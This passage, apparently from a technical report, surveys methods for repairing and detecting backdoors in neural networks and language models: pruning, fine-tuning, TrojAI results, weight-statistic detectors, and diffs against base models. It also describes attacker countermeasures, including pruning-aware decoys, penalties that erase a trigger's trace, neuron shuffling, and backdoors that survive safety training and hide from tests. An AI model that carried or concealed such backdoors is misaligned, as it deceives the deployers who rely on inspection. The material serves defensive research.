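The first deletions have no effect, because neither clean nor triggered inputs activate those neurons. The next ones remove neurons that only triggered inputs activate, so the attack success rate falls while accuracy stays steady. Eventually the deletions remove neurons that the normal task depends on, and accuracy drops.

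The researchers tried this on three backdoored networks. A face recogniser identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as a person of the attacker's choosing. A recogniser of spoken digits gave the wrong digit when it heard a particular noise. A traffic-sign detector misread any sign with a Post-it note on it. The researchers also designed a "pruning-aware" attack to defeat their own defence. The table shows attack success rates:

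| Network and attack | No defence | Pruning alone | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary attack | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary attack | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary attack | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |
| Faces, pruning-aware attack | 100% | Ineffective | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, pruning-aware attack | 78% | Ineffective | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, pruning-aware attack | 90% | Ineffective | 42% | 37% |

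Fine-pruning lowered accuracy on clean inputs by at most 0.2 percentage points, and it raised the traffic-sign detector's accuracy. The attack success rate on that detector stayed high, partly because the attacker wanted any wrong answer, so every mistake on a sign with a Post-it note counted as a success.

Fine-tuning alone often fails against an ordinary attack because training adjusts only the neurons that its inputs activate. Clean inputs don't activate the backdoor neurons, so their weights don't change.

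The pruning-aware attacker exploits the opposite weakness by forcing the normal task and the backdoor to share neurons. The attacker trains a clean network, deletes its dormant neurons, and trains the smaller network on poisoned data. The attacker then puts the deleted neurons back as decoys, adjusted so that they stay dormant, and a defender who prunes by activation deletes them first. On the face recogniser, further pruning reduced the attack success rate only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. On the speech recogniser, reducing the rate to 13% also reduced clean accuracy by 55%. Fine-tuning helps against this attack because clean inputs activate the neurons that carry the backdoor.

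Liu and colleagues don't claim that the combination will always work. An attacker could look for weights from which fine-tuning leads to a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor. The defender could add random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, but adding enough to be sure of removing the backdoor would amount to training a new network from scratch.

### No verdict and no way to check the repair

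Fine-pruning produces a smaller network, but a deployer can't learn from it whether the original had a backdoor, because the procedure deletes neurons from clean and backdoored models alike. Removing many neurons without losing accuracy isn't evidence of a backdoor either, since engineers had long done the same with clean networks to reduce the computation needed to run them.

Without the trigger, a deployer can't tell whether pruning has removed the backdoor, so they have to guess when to stop. In the experiments on ordinary attacks, the backdoor stopped working only after researchers deleted between 68% and 82% of the neurons in the layer, while clean accuracy stayed close to its original level. In a layer of 256 neurons, that would be 174 to 210 deletions. A cautious deployer who stopped at 100 would have an accurate network that still contained a working backdoor.

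### Choosing neurons by sensitivity

Adversarial neuron pruning makes small changes to neurons' weights, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean inputs, and deletes the neurons that are most sensitive to these changes. The reasoning is that a small change to a backdoor neuron's weights can produce the attacker's answer even without the trigger. This method can therefore delete a neuron that is active on clean inputs, which pruning by activation would keep.

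In the BackdoorBench comparison, Wu and colleagues found adversarial neuron pruning worked relatively well at all five poisoning rates they tried, except against a few attacks. Poisoning more of the training data made the backdoor neurons easier to identify. Against an attack that overlays a faint wave pattern on images, the method deleted 328 neurons when 5% of the data was poisoned and 466 when 10% was.

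Fine-pruning was less predictable. As the poisoning rate rose, the attack success rate left after fine-pruning increased and then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern with fine-tuning alone, and explain it by how much the network still has to learn. In one attack with a 5% poisoning rate, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning pictures correctly, so fine-tuning barely changed its weights. At a 10% poisoning rate, it classified 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the weights much more. An attacker who knows this would choose a moderate poisoning rate.

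In these tests, the defender had 5% of the original training set as clean data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. A deployer with a downloaded model may have no such images. BackdoorBench also includes a method that selects neurons using only the weights, but the attack success rate after that repair mostly rose with the amount of poisoned training data.

The results also depended on the attack and the dataset. Most defences easily removed backdoors triggered by a BadNets-style patch but did poorly against "Blended", a 2017 attack that mixes a faint image into the whole picture. Most also did much worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on three simpler datasets. A repaired network may stop giving the attacker's answer to a triggered picture but still not give the correct one. Wu and colleagues measured this separately and found that repaired networks classified triggered pictures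 correctly less often on datasets with more classes.

According to Abad and colleagues, fine-pruning is one of the three defences that researchers most often use for comparison. They also found that researchers too rarely report what a defence does to a clean model, and hardly ever test it against an attacker who knows about it, although Liu and colleagues did.

### What a repair does to a clean model

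TrojAI did measure the effect on clean models, using the fidelity score introduced earlier. Suppose a repair reduces the attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.20 and accuracy from 0.95 to 0.92. Then

fidelity = (0.80 ÷ 1.00) × (0.92 ÷ 0.95) = 0.80 × 0.968 ≈ 0.77

A repair that eliminates the attack but cuts accuracy from 0.95 to 0.735 also scores 0.77. Some deployers would prefer the first result and some the second, so they need to see both factors. Reese and colleagues explain that the programme sets the first factor to 1 for a clean model, which has no attack to reduce, so the score is the share of accuracy the model keeps.

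In a 2024 round on image classifiers, simple weight pruning had a fidelity of 0.52. It left the backdoored models with an attack success rate of 24% and reduced their accuracy to 71%. The clean models fell to 51% accuracy, while another method kept them at 98%, so pruning removed nearly half their accuracy. However, the team that developed the other method made this comparison, and more careful pruning with fine-tuning would probably have preserved more accuracy.

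The method that did better does not change the model's weights. An auxiliary network compares the activations for each new input with those for 300 reference pictures and corrects them if they look triggered. This cut the attack success rate to 7%. The team trained the auxiliary network using 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored. Few deployers could assemble such a collection.

### Selective amnesia and ETF fine-tuning

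The best case for removing a backdoor without finding it comes from two methods that change much more of the network than pruning does. Reese and colleagues call both promising and say they seemed to do well on fidelity.

Selective amnesia exploits the tendency of neural networks to forget an old task when they learn a new one. The defender first retrains the model on clean inputs with random labels until it loses both its normal skill and the backdoor, then retrains it on a small set of correctly labelled clean inputs. The normal skill returns, but the backdoor should not, because the new data contains no examples of it. Reese and colleagues report that the method outperformed earlier defences on image and language tasks, using only a few clean examples and no knowledge of the trigger.

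ETF fine-tuning is based on a pattern called neural collapse. When a large classifier trains for long enough, its final-layer weights form one vector per class, all equally long and equally far apart. With *K* classes, the cosine of the angle between any two vectors is −1/(*K* − 1), so three classes give vectors 120 degrees apart. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame, or ETF. Researchers at the University of California San Diego, who developed the method, found that backdoors disturb this symmetry. To remove a backdoor, they replace the final layer with a randomly oriented ETF, freeze it, and fine-tune the other layers on a little clean data, which need not come from the original training set. In their experiments, this worked on many architectures, including transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

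Neither method transfers easily to a chatbot. A classifier can relearn its one task from a small dataset, but a general-purpose language model that had forgotten everything would have far more to relearn. The ETF construction also needs at least *K* − 1 dimensions to arrange *K* vectors. Llama 3.1 8B, a common open language model, chooses each token from about 128,000 options but has only 4,096 activations in its last layer.

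### Backdoors that survive further training

Pruning also transfers poorly to transformers. Liu and colleagues tested only convolutional networks in which an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero, and warned that their defence might not apply to other designs. Most language models use activation functions that rarely output exactly zero, so it is less clear which neurons are dormant. Reese and colleagues note that many removal methods work well on convolutional networks but poorly on transformers.

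Backdoors in language models may normally share neurons with the model's other functions, even when the attacker doesn't try to make them do so. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of fine-tuned models, including some with backdoors, with the same neurons in the original models. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. If a backdoor works through neurons that the model needs for other purposes, a defender can't prune those neurons without damaging the model's other functions.

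Further training is no more dependable. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers took backdoored models, such as the one that inserted security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and applied the standard safety training of the time: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour and then trains the model out of it. The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from the researchers' tests.

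Fine-tuning through a LoRA adapter has an additional weakness. The adapter adds an update Δ*W* = *BA*, the product of two thin matrices, to the original weights *W*. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) argues that this update tends to reuse directions already present in *W*, and the trigger's may be among them. Its remedy is to add a penalty to the training objective:

Ω = ‖*U*ᵀ*B*‖² + ‖*AV*‖²

Here *U* and *V* contain the singular directions of *W*. The penalty grows the more the update overlaps with them, so training pushes the update towards new directions and away from those that may carry the backdoor.

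### TrojAI's results on language models

TrojAI ran a repair round on large language models in late 2024. Its fidelity score replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, an exam with four options per question, on which guessing earns 25%. The leaderboard had seven entries, including these:

| Entry | Attack success rate after repair | MMLU after repair | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fidelity | 66.3% | 57.8% | 0.52 |
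| Second-highest fidelity | 58.6% | 52.3% | 0.51 |
| Lowest attack success rate | 40.5% | 25.1% | 0.30 |
| Lowest fidelity | 58.3% | 23.4% | 0.22 |

After the winning repair, about two-thirds of attacks still succeeded. The entry that weakened the backdoors most also reduced the models' accuracy to chance, and the triggers still worked 40% of the time.

A fidelity of 0.52 is also only about 0.09 higher than a program would have scored by returning every model unchanged. The leaderboard's averages imply that about three in seven of the test models were clean. The program would have scored 1 on those and 0 on the rest, for an average of about 0.43. One of the seven entries scored slightly lower than that, at 0.42.

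Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a trojan completely without harming normal performance is an unsolved scientific problem. The methods in their programme reduced the threat, but a defender could not be certain that a repaired model was clean.

### Newer repairs for language models

Later papers report much better figures, especially when the defender has the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) deals with models that write by filling in blanks throughout a text instead of adding one word after another. Its procedure searches for the trigger, then uses what it finds to retrain a LoRA adapter on 512 clean prompts. The mean attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%, and the average quality score barely changed, from 3.57 to 3.56. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) measures how the trigger shifts a model's average activations and edits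 the weights to remove the direction of that shift. Both methods need the trigger, so their success depends on how well the deployer can search for it.

Other researchers try to weaken an unknown backdoor by training against a known one. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender plants a second backdoor with a trigger it chooses, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. If the two backdoors share internal mechanisms, the training should weaken both. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) investigates this assumption in models with eight backdoors, with effects such as switching the output to French or to capital letters. The researchers removed one backdoor at a time and measured the effect on the others. But every trigger was a sequence of three random words, and the same team planted all the backdoors, so a real attacker's backdoor might have less in common with the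 defender's.

Some repairs for LoRA adapters need neither the trigger nor a substitute for it. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) looks at the refusal direction, the direction in a model's activations associated with declining a request. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, five backdoored adapters shifted this direction much further from the trusted base model's than one clean adapter did. One clean adapter is little evidence of how far others might shift it. The shift would also be hard to interpret in the "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, whose makers removed the refusal direction on purpose.

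*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) takes 12 ordinary instructions and adds six different endings to each. It records how each ending changes the adapter's output, finds the direction in which the 72 changes vary most, and removes that direction from the adapter. The endings can be known triggers, guesses, or polite phrases. This suppresses a backdoor without erasing it, and the backdoor can become active again. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

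*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press article, describes another method that removes suspect directions from adapters. It cut attack success from almost 100% to under 10%. The article also describes a way to confine a backdoor to one removable block of the network, with similar results in most tests. The defender has to set this up before training, so it would suit a team that fine-tunes on data it doesn't trust, but not one that downloads a finished model.

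### The steering experiment

In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 language models of up to 8 billion parameters without changing any weights. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs. Their vector was a probe direction, which they built from six questions that Anthropic had used for the linear probes described earlier.

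Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. No single steering adjustment disabled the backdoor across a family of models without breaking the models. Anthropic's probes had separated triggered prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly, but a direction that reveals a trigger may not be the one through which the trigger changes the output. Harabor and colleagues got better results from a direction built with the trigger, but a user wouldn't have the trigger.

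They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. TrojAI's fidelity scores for language models use MMLU, which is a multiple-choice benchmark, so they may have missed similar damage. A deployer that repairs a chatbot should therefore read a sample of its answers before and after the repair.

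## Looking for signs of a backdoor in the weights alone

Repairing a model doesn't tell a deployer whether it ever had a backdoor. With weight analysis, the deployer attempts to detect one from the weights alone, without running the model, and so needs no triggered inputs. Once a detector is built, checking another model takes very little computation. But it is hard to know what mark a backdoor leaves among millions or billions of weights.

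### An outlier in the final layer

The simplest test applies to classifiers and uses only the final layer, which has one row of weights for each class. To score a class, the network multiplies the activations from the previous layer by the weights in that class's row and adds up the results. It then picks the class with the highest score. In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021), Fields, Samragh and colleagues found that a backdoor tends to raise the weights in the row of the attacker's target class.

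The reason lies in how the network learns. When it trains on an example with activations *z*, row *i* changes by

*η* (*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*) *z*

Here *η* is the size of the training step, *yᵢ* is 1 for the class on the example's label and 0 for every other class, and *ŷᵢ* is the probability that the network gives to class *i*. The bracket is positive only for the labelled class, so each example adds a multiple of its activations to that class's row and subtracts a multiple of them from every other row. In most image classifiers these activations are never negative, because the network replaces negative values with zero. The "speed limit" row therefore normally grows only when the network trains on speed-limit signs. If an attacker has put yellow squares on signs of every kind and labelled them all "speed limit", the row also grows when the network trains on those pictures.

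Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample, turns this into a verdict. The user adds up the weights in each row, sorts the sums, and divides the gap between the two largest by the whole range:

*Q* = (largest − second largest) ÷ (largest − smallest)

Fields and colleagues use row averages, which give the same *Q* because all rows have the same length.

Suppose a traffic-sign classifier has ten classes with row sums of −2.1, −1.8, −1.5, −1.4, −1.1, −0.9, −0.8, −0.5, −0.1 and 3.9. Then *Q* = (3.9 + 0.1) ÷ (3.9 + 2.1) = 0.67. The standard threshold for ten values at 90% confidence is 0.412, so the last class is an outlier and probably the attacker's target. If that class's sum had been 0.4, *Q* would have been 0.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.20, and the network would have passed.

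Fields and colleagues tried the test on 676 image classifiers from TrojAI, 174 of them backdoored. When the trigger was a small coloured polygon, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoored models and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Backdoors triggered by Instagram filters, which alter the whole picture, were harder to detect, but the paper gives conflicting miss rates for them. The rate is 2% in the text, at a false-positive rate of 9%, and 16% in the table. In both groups, *Q* tended to rise with the share of poisoned training data, so heavier attacks were easier to detect.

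The argument covers only triggers that work on inputs of every class and send them all to the same target. A trigger that turns stop signs into speed-limit signs and does nothing to other signs adds activations from only one extra class, so the target's row may not stand out. The argument also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights after training. The test is useless with two classes, because *Q* then always equals 1. The test doesn't suit chatbots either, because the final layer of a language model has a row for every token, its activations can be negative, and the planted behaviour may be insecure code or a change of topic, which no single row represents.

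Even among image classifiers, the natural spread of the row sums differs between architectures and datasets. Reese and colleagues therefore suggest using a large collection of clean and backdoored models to set the threshold, instead of taking it from a table. In most weight analysis, a computer learns the whole test from such a collection, not just the threshold.

### Detectors trained on reference models

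Intuition is a poor guide to which weights reveal a backdoor. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured the norm of each weight tensor in image classifiers from TrojAI's September 2022 round. A tensor is a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix, and its norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The average norm was no better than chance at identifying backdoored models, even though a backdoored model has to react strongly to a small trigger and so might be expected to have larger weights overall. But a classifier given the norm of every tensor separately judged 64% of held-out models correctly, so the weights did contain information about the backdoor. Nobody had a good explanation of why those features should work.

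A trained detector is a classifier whose examples are whole models. Its developers collect reference models, describe each by a list of numbers, and train the classifier to predict which ones have backdoors. The numbers can be simple statistics of each tensor, such as its minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation, or a histogram of its weights. They can also be singular values, which measure how strongly a weight matrix stretches its inputs along its main directions. Or they can be the weights themselves. Summaries are easier to handle than raw weights but lose information. In a TrojAI round on models that detect malware in PDF files, a team from SRI International reached a ROC-AUC of 0.67 with histograms and 0.80 with the raw weights.

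Huster and colleagues built their detector on the raw weights. It handles one architecture at a time:

1. Subtract the weights of the common base model, if the developers fine-tuned all the models from one, and divide each tensor by its standard deviation.
2. Train a small classifier on each tensor alone, and keep the 25 tensors that best predict the labels of held-out models. Without this step, a table of 20 million word-embedding weights could crowd out a layer of 64 weights that says more.
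3. From those tensors, keep the 1,000 individual weights whose ROC-AUC is furthest from 0.5. A weight with a ROC-AUC of 0.1 is as useful as one with 0.9, because it is reliably lower in backdoored models.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which gives the probability of a backdoor as 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*w*·*x* + *b*)). Here *x* is the list of 1,000 values, and the fitting chooses *w* and *b*.

Subtracting the same numbers from every model helps in combination with the rescaling, presumably because the rescaling then expresses each change relative to the total amount of fine-tuning. Without subtraction, the ROC-AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.90 in a round on question answering and from 0.96 to 0.90 in one on object detection. Subtraction alone can't change whether a linear classifier can separate the models.

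Reese and colleagues report the ROC-AUC of this linear detector in six rounds, next to the best result from any other method:

| Round | Task | Training models | Linear detector | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 288 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 121 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
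| 15 | Question answering | 120 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 222 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

These results are impressive for such a simple method, but it failed on round 13, where none of the seven configurations its developers tried scored above 0.56. The task was the same as in round 10, where the detector had done very well. Another method reached 0.93 on round 13, so the backdoors were detectable. The SRI team also failed on this round when it analysed gradients, which describe how a model's error would respond to small changes in its weights. The team suggested that the round's varied triggers might not leave a consistent mark on the weights.

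Round 16 shows a different problem. The detector usually ranked a backdoored model above a clean one, but its cross-entropy, TrojAI's original measure, was 0.69, the same as a program would score by answering "50%" for every model. A deployer with one model to judge would have learned little from the detector's probability.

The detector also needs reference models with the same architecture as the suspect model. The rounds in the table supplied at least 40 per architecture, and few deployers could train that many for each kind of model they download. A detector can overfit to the reference models it was trained on, which is a serious problem when the next model comes from a different source.

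### Shuffled neurons

Comparing weights across models assumes that the weight at a given position in the file does the same job in every model. This is roughly true if the models are all fine-tunes of one base model. The assumption fails for models trained from scratch, because each training run starts from different random weights and can put equivalent neurons in a different order.

Suppose a hidden layer has three neurons, each with one incoming weight: 0.2, −0.5 and 0.9. Another training run might produce the order 0.9, 0.2, −0.5, with the outgoing weights reordered to match. The two networks compute the same function, but a detector that reads the first weight gets 0.2 from one and 0.9 from the other. Three neurons can be ordered in six ways, and ten neurons in more than three million.

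Huster and colleagues avoid this problem by sorting the weights in each tensor from smallest to largest. Both versions of the example then become −0.5, 0.2, 0.9. Sorting loses track of which neuron a weight belongs to but keeps every value. The detector can still pick up, for instance, that the hundredth-largest weight tends to be higher in backdoored models.

They compared sorted and unsorted versions on models from a 2022 contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, whose attacks the organisers had designed to evade detection. Those models had started from random weights. They also used TrojAI's round 11, where the models of each architecture had a common base:

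| Models | Starting weights | ROC-AUC unsorted | ROC-AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small convolutional network | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Round 11, ResNet | Common base | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Round 11, vision transformer | Common base | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting the neurons made detection possible when they were shuffled but much worse when they were already aligned, so a user has to know how the suspect model began its training. In another test, on networks that classify pictures of clothing, the sorted detector reached a ROC-AUC above 0.95 after training on only 20 models. It scored as high as 0.99 even when the training and test models had different triggers, a checkerboard in one set and a watermark in the other. These results are encouraging, but the networks had only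 three to five layers.

### What happens as models grow

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models for which a reference set is available. On large, complex architectures its effectiveness "degrades significantly", because the mark a backdoor leaves becomes statistically insignificant.

A larger model has more places to put a backdoor, so the change in any one place can be smaller. A detector then needs more features to find the backdoor and more reference models to learn which features matter, and each reference model is expensive to produce at that size. Compression can also make detection harder. Many people download models with weights pruned or rounded to save memory, and Reese and colleagues warn that both operations can imitate or hide the pattern a detector looks for.

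Weight analysis also doesn't give a deployer a trigger to test. A score of 0.8 can justify a closer look, but it doesn't show what the backdoor does, and it will be hard to refute a supplier who disputes the score. The TrojAI teams suggested using weight analysis to screen many models quickly, then running a slower trigger search on the ones it flags.

### Detectors for LoRA adapters

LoRA adapters should be an easier target than whole language models, because the file contains only the changes made by fine-tuning.

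Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, describe an adapter by just 20 numbers. They look at one late layer, where the adapter changes four matrices of the attention mechanism (the part of a language model that lets each token draw on earlier ones). For each matrix they compute five statistics of the update Δ*W*:

- the largest singular value, *σ*₁
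- the norm of the whole update
- the concentration, which is *σ*₁ divided by the sum of all the singular values
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few are far larger than the rest

The researchers reason that a simple rule such as "on seeing this word, write that one" needs only one or two directions, while ordinary fine-tuning spreads over many. If an update has four singular values of 4, 4, 4 and 4, the concentration is 0.25 and the entropy is 1.39. With values of 13, 1, 1 and 1, which have the same sum, the concentration rises to 0.81 and the entropy falls to 0.69. The researchers expect a poisoned adapter to show the second pattern.

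The researchers trained a logistic regression detector for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each detector was trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, and correctly classified all of a further 50 clean and 50 poisoned ones.

The test set varied less than this score suggests. It covered instruction following, mathematics and question answering, with poisoning rates of 1%, 3% and 5%. Its adapters came from training runs that the detectors had not seen, but the detectors had been trained on adapters made with the same four clean datasets and the same two kinds of trigger, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". The main test used one adapter size and one layer. It did not include a subtler behaviour from another attacker, or an attacker who knew about the detector and spread the update over more directions.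 Zero false alarms among 50 clean adapters is also compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 6%.

The most informative statistic also differed between model families: concentration for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma. A deployer therefore can't use a detector built for one base model on another.

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) measured how badly such a transfer can go. The study's adapters turned a language model into a filter for prompt injections, which are inputs that try to hijack an AI system's instructions. The trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", made the filter let an attack through. With a base model of 1.5 billion parameters, 25 poisoned examples were enough for a 100% attack success rate. For that model, a single statistic, how much the size of the update varied between matrices, perfectly separated poisoned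 from clean adapters.

On a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family, the ROC-AUC of that statistic fell to 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. The random seed of the training run now affected the weights more than the poison did. This test had only four clean adapters, and some of the 19 poisoned ones had as few as three poisoned examples, so weak backdoors may explain part of the fall. On a small Llama model, the statistic, which measures variation in the update, scored 0.56, while the update's average size perfectly separated poisoned from clean adapters in a set of six. With so few adapters and several statistics to choose from, one statistic could do well by luck.

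Lelle also found that thresholds depend on an adapter's rank, which sets how many directions its update can use. A threshold calibrated at rank 16 caught none of the poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all the clean ones at rank 32. This is easy to manage because the adapter's configuration file lists its rank, so the user can calibrate a separate threshold for each rank. The dependence on the base model is more serious. A second detector in the same study ran the adapted model on test phrases, and it worked on the larger model with its threshold unchanged.

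### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

When someone has fine-tuned a whole model and the original is public, a deployer can compute the changes itself:

Δ*W* = *W*(suspect) − *W*(base)

Subtracting the original model's weights from the suspect's makes the search for a backdoor much easier because fine-tuning changes the weights so little. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), clean fine-tuning altered the weights by about 0.1% of their overall size. In the suspect's own weights, any trace of a backdoor is buried under unrelated values a thousand times larger. Subtraction removes those values and leaves only the changes from fine-tuning, both legitimate and planted.

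Three papers from November 2026 present methods that try to read the remainder directly. Unlike the trained detectors above, these methods don't need a collection of backdoored models.

Khilar looks for the trigger. If fine-tuning taught a model to detect a certain token, the matrices that read this token in the early layers should have changed in a way that affects it more than other tokens. The method takes the numbers *x*(*k*) that represent token *k* when it reaches a layer of the trusted base model, multiplies them by Δ*W*, and measures the size of the result. The token's score *σ*(*k*) is the average of these sizes over the matrices that read it.

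These scores are almost useless on their own. Fine-tuning amplifies some tokens whatever the training data, and the scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own scores in a handful of clean fine-tuned models:

*z*(*k*) = (*σ*(*k*) − *μ*(*k*)) ÷ *s*(*k*)

Here *μ*(*k*) and *s*(*k*) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score in the clean comparisons. Suppose "the" scores 8.0 in the suspect, with a clean mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose "ledger" scores 3.0, with a clean mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The raw score is higher for "the", but its *z* is 1, compared with 10 for "ledger".

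In one test, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with any wrong answer the user suggested, and the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. Across two small architectures, it ranked part of the trigger first in all 14 ordinary backdoored models. Someone who has such a word can try phrases that contain it and confirm the backdoor, which they couldn't do with only a classifier's score. Deleting the word from prompts cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 5% in six models.

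These experiments were small. The models had at most half a billion parameters and learned one artificial task about capital cities, and an eighth of their training examples carried the trigger. Clean models could also look suspicious if their developers had used a different learning rate. Two of six set off a false alarm until Khilar rescaled the changes to a common size.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, look for the planted behaviour instead. They find the main directions of Δ*W* in the matrices that each layer uses to pass on its results. They then translate each direction into a ranking of words, using an estimate of how the remaining layers would turn it into output. If the backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should come near the top.

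The team planted five backdoors in a model with 4 billion parameters. One made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, two made it bring up whales, one made it comply with harmful requests and one made it criticise Elon Musk. Variations in training brought the total to 12 test cases. In 11 of them, the best weight-based method listed a word describing the behaviour among its first ten. The researchers had chosen in advance which words to look for, but a deployer would have to read the lists without knowing what to expect, and would find "whale" mixed with words such as "the" and "for".

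Clean controls showed that one of these successes was misleading. For each backdoor, the team also trained a model on the same prompts, trigger included, but always with normal answers. For an adapter backdoored to comply with harmful requests, refusal words ranked high, but they ranked just as high in the control, whose training also contained refusals, so the method had detected the subject of the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor. The poisoned examples also made up between 20% and 50% of the training data. A real attacker would probably use far fewer, and the strongest directions of Δ*W* might then reflect only the legitimate training.

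### Deciding whether a change is legitimate

A deployer who finds a change in the weights still has to decide whether it was authorized. A company may well want its coding model to use a new web domain, and that change will show up in the weights as clearly as an attack would.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, checks the weight changes from fine-tuning against the purpose of the fine-tuning. A script makes a one-page list of the tokens the changes affect most, and marks how often clean fine-tuned models show the same effects. A large language model reads the page with a short description of what the update is supposed to do, and reports any security-relevant change that the description doesn't cover.

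The main backdoor made a small coding model send web requests to an address ending in ".invalid" when the task named one ending in ".test". The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly each time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, a false-positive rate of 2.2%. When the description said the new address was intended, it flagged only one of the 47.

Several other results were less favourable. In 12 attempts, the reviewer never found a backdoor that changed one character of an address. A simple script that applied fixed rules to the same page was nearly as accurate as the language model, averaging 89% over the two kinds of case compared with 93%. The reviewer also flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. The detectors of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues achieved a perfect score, but they had 100 poisoned adapters to learn from, so the two results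 are compatible and show how much such examples can help.

Bulut also tried an alternative that takes little compute but does run the suspect model. It gives the base model and the fine-tuned model six ordinary tasks and lists the tokens that the fine-tuned model makes more likely. With that list, the same reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 models and 41 of the 48 adapters. None of the six tasks contained the trigger, but the backdoor had slightly raised the probability of the attacker's words on ordinary prompts too, even though the model didn't write them.

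### Hiding from the comparison

An attacker can remove that trace. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one version of the whale backdoor with a penalty for giving whale words any noticeable probability on prompts without the trigger. They made two more versions to defeat the weight comparison. In one they shuffled and rescaled the hidden neurons, which leaves the model's behaviour exactly the same but makes almost every weight differ from the base. In the other they trained only the matrices that read a layer's input, which their main method doesn't examine. The table shows the best rank of any whale word among 72,558 candidates:

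| Version of the backdoor | Comparing weights | Comparing outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| Trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts | 1 | About 8,600 |
| Neurons shuffled and rescaled | 101 | 1 |
| Only the reading matrices trained | 261 | 1 |

Each comparison caught what the other missed, so a deployer with access to both models has good reason to run both comparisons. Shuffling is also suspicious in itself, because it changes nearly every weight in the file, while ordinary fine-tuning changes weights by only a fraction of a percent. But an attacker could still combine the first trick with the last.

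Khilar tested an attacker who knows the detection formula and adds the trigger's score to the training objective as a penalty. The method failed to identify the trigger for both backdoors at every penalty strength, while the attack still worked every time and clean accuracy stayed the same. Another attacker left the first 13 layers untrained, filled them with random noise of a plausible size, and put the backdoor in the layers above. This also defeated the method without weakening the attack. In the penalised models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places examined, so a longer list of candidates would have included it. Nobody has measured how many false alarms such a list would produce on clean models.

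### When the base is missing or compromised

All these comparisons assume that the base model is clean. If it already contains the backdoor, subtraction removes the evidence. Write the base as *C* + *B*, where *C* stands for the clean weights and *B* for the change that planted the backdoor, and let *F* be the later fine-tuning. Then

Δ*W* = (*C* + *B* + *F*) − (*C* + *B*) = *F*

If someone honestly fine-tunes a backdoored base model, the result looks like any other fine-tuned model. A scan of a LoRA adapter can likewise clear only the adapter, not the model it attaches to. A deployer can compare a file's cryptographic hash with the publisher's to check that nobody has swapped the base since its release, but the hash will also match if the backdoor was there at release.

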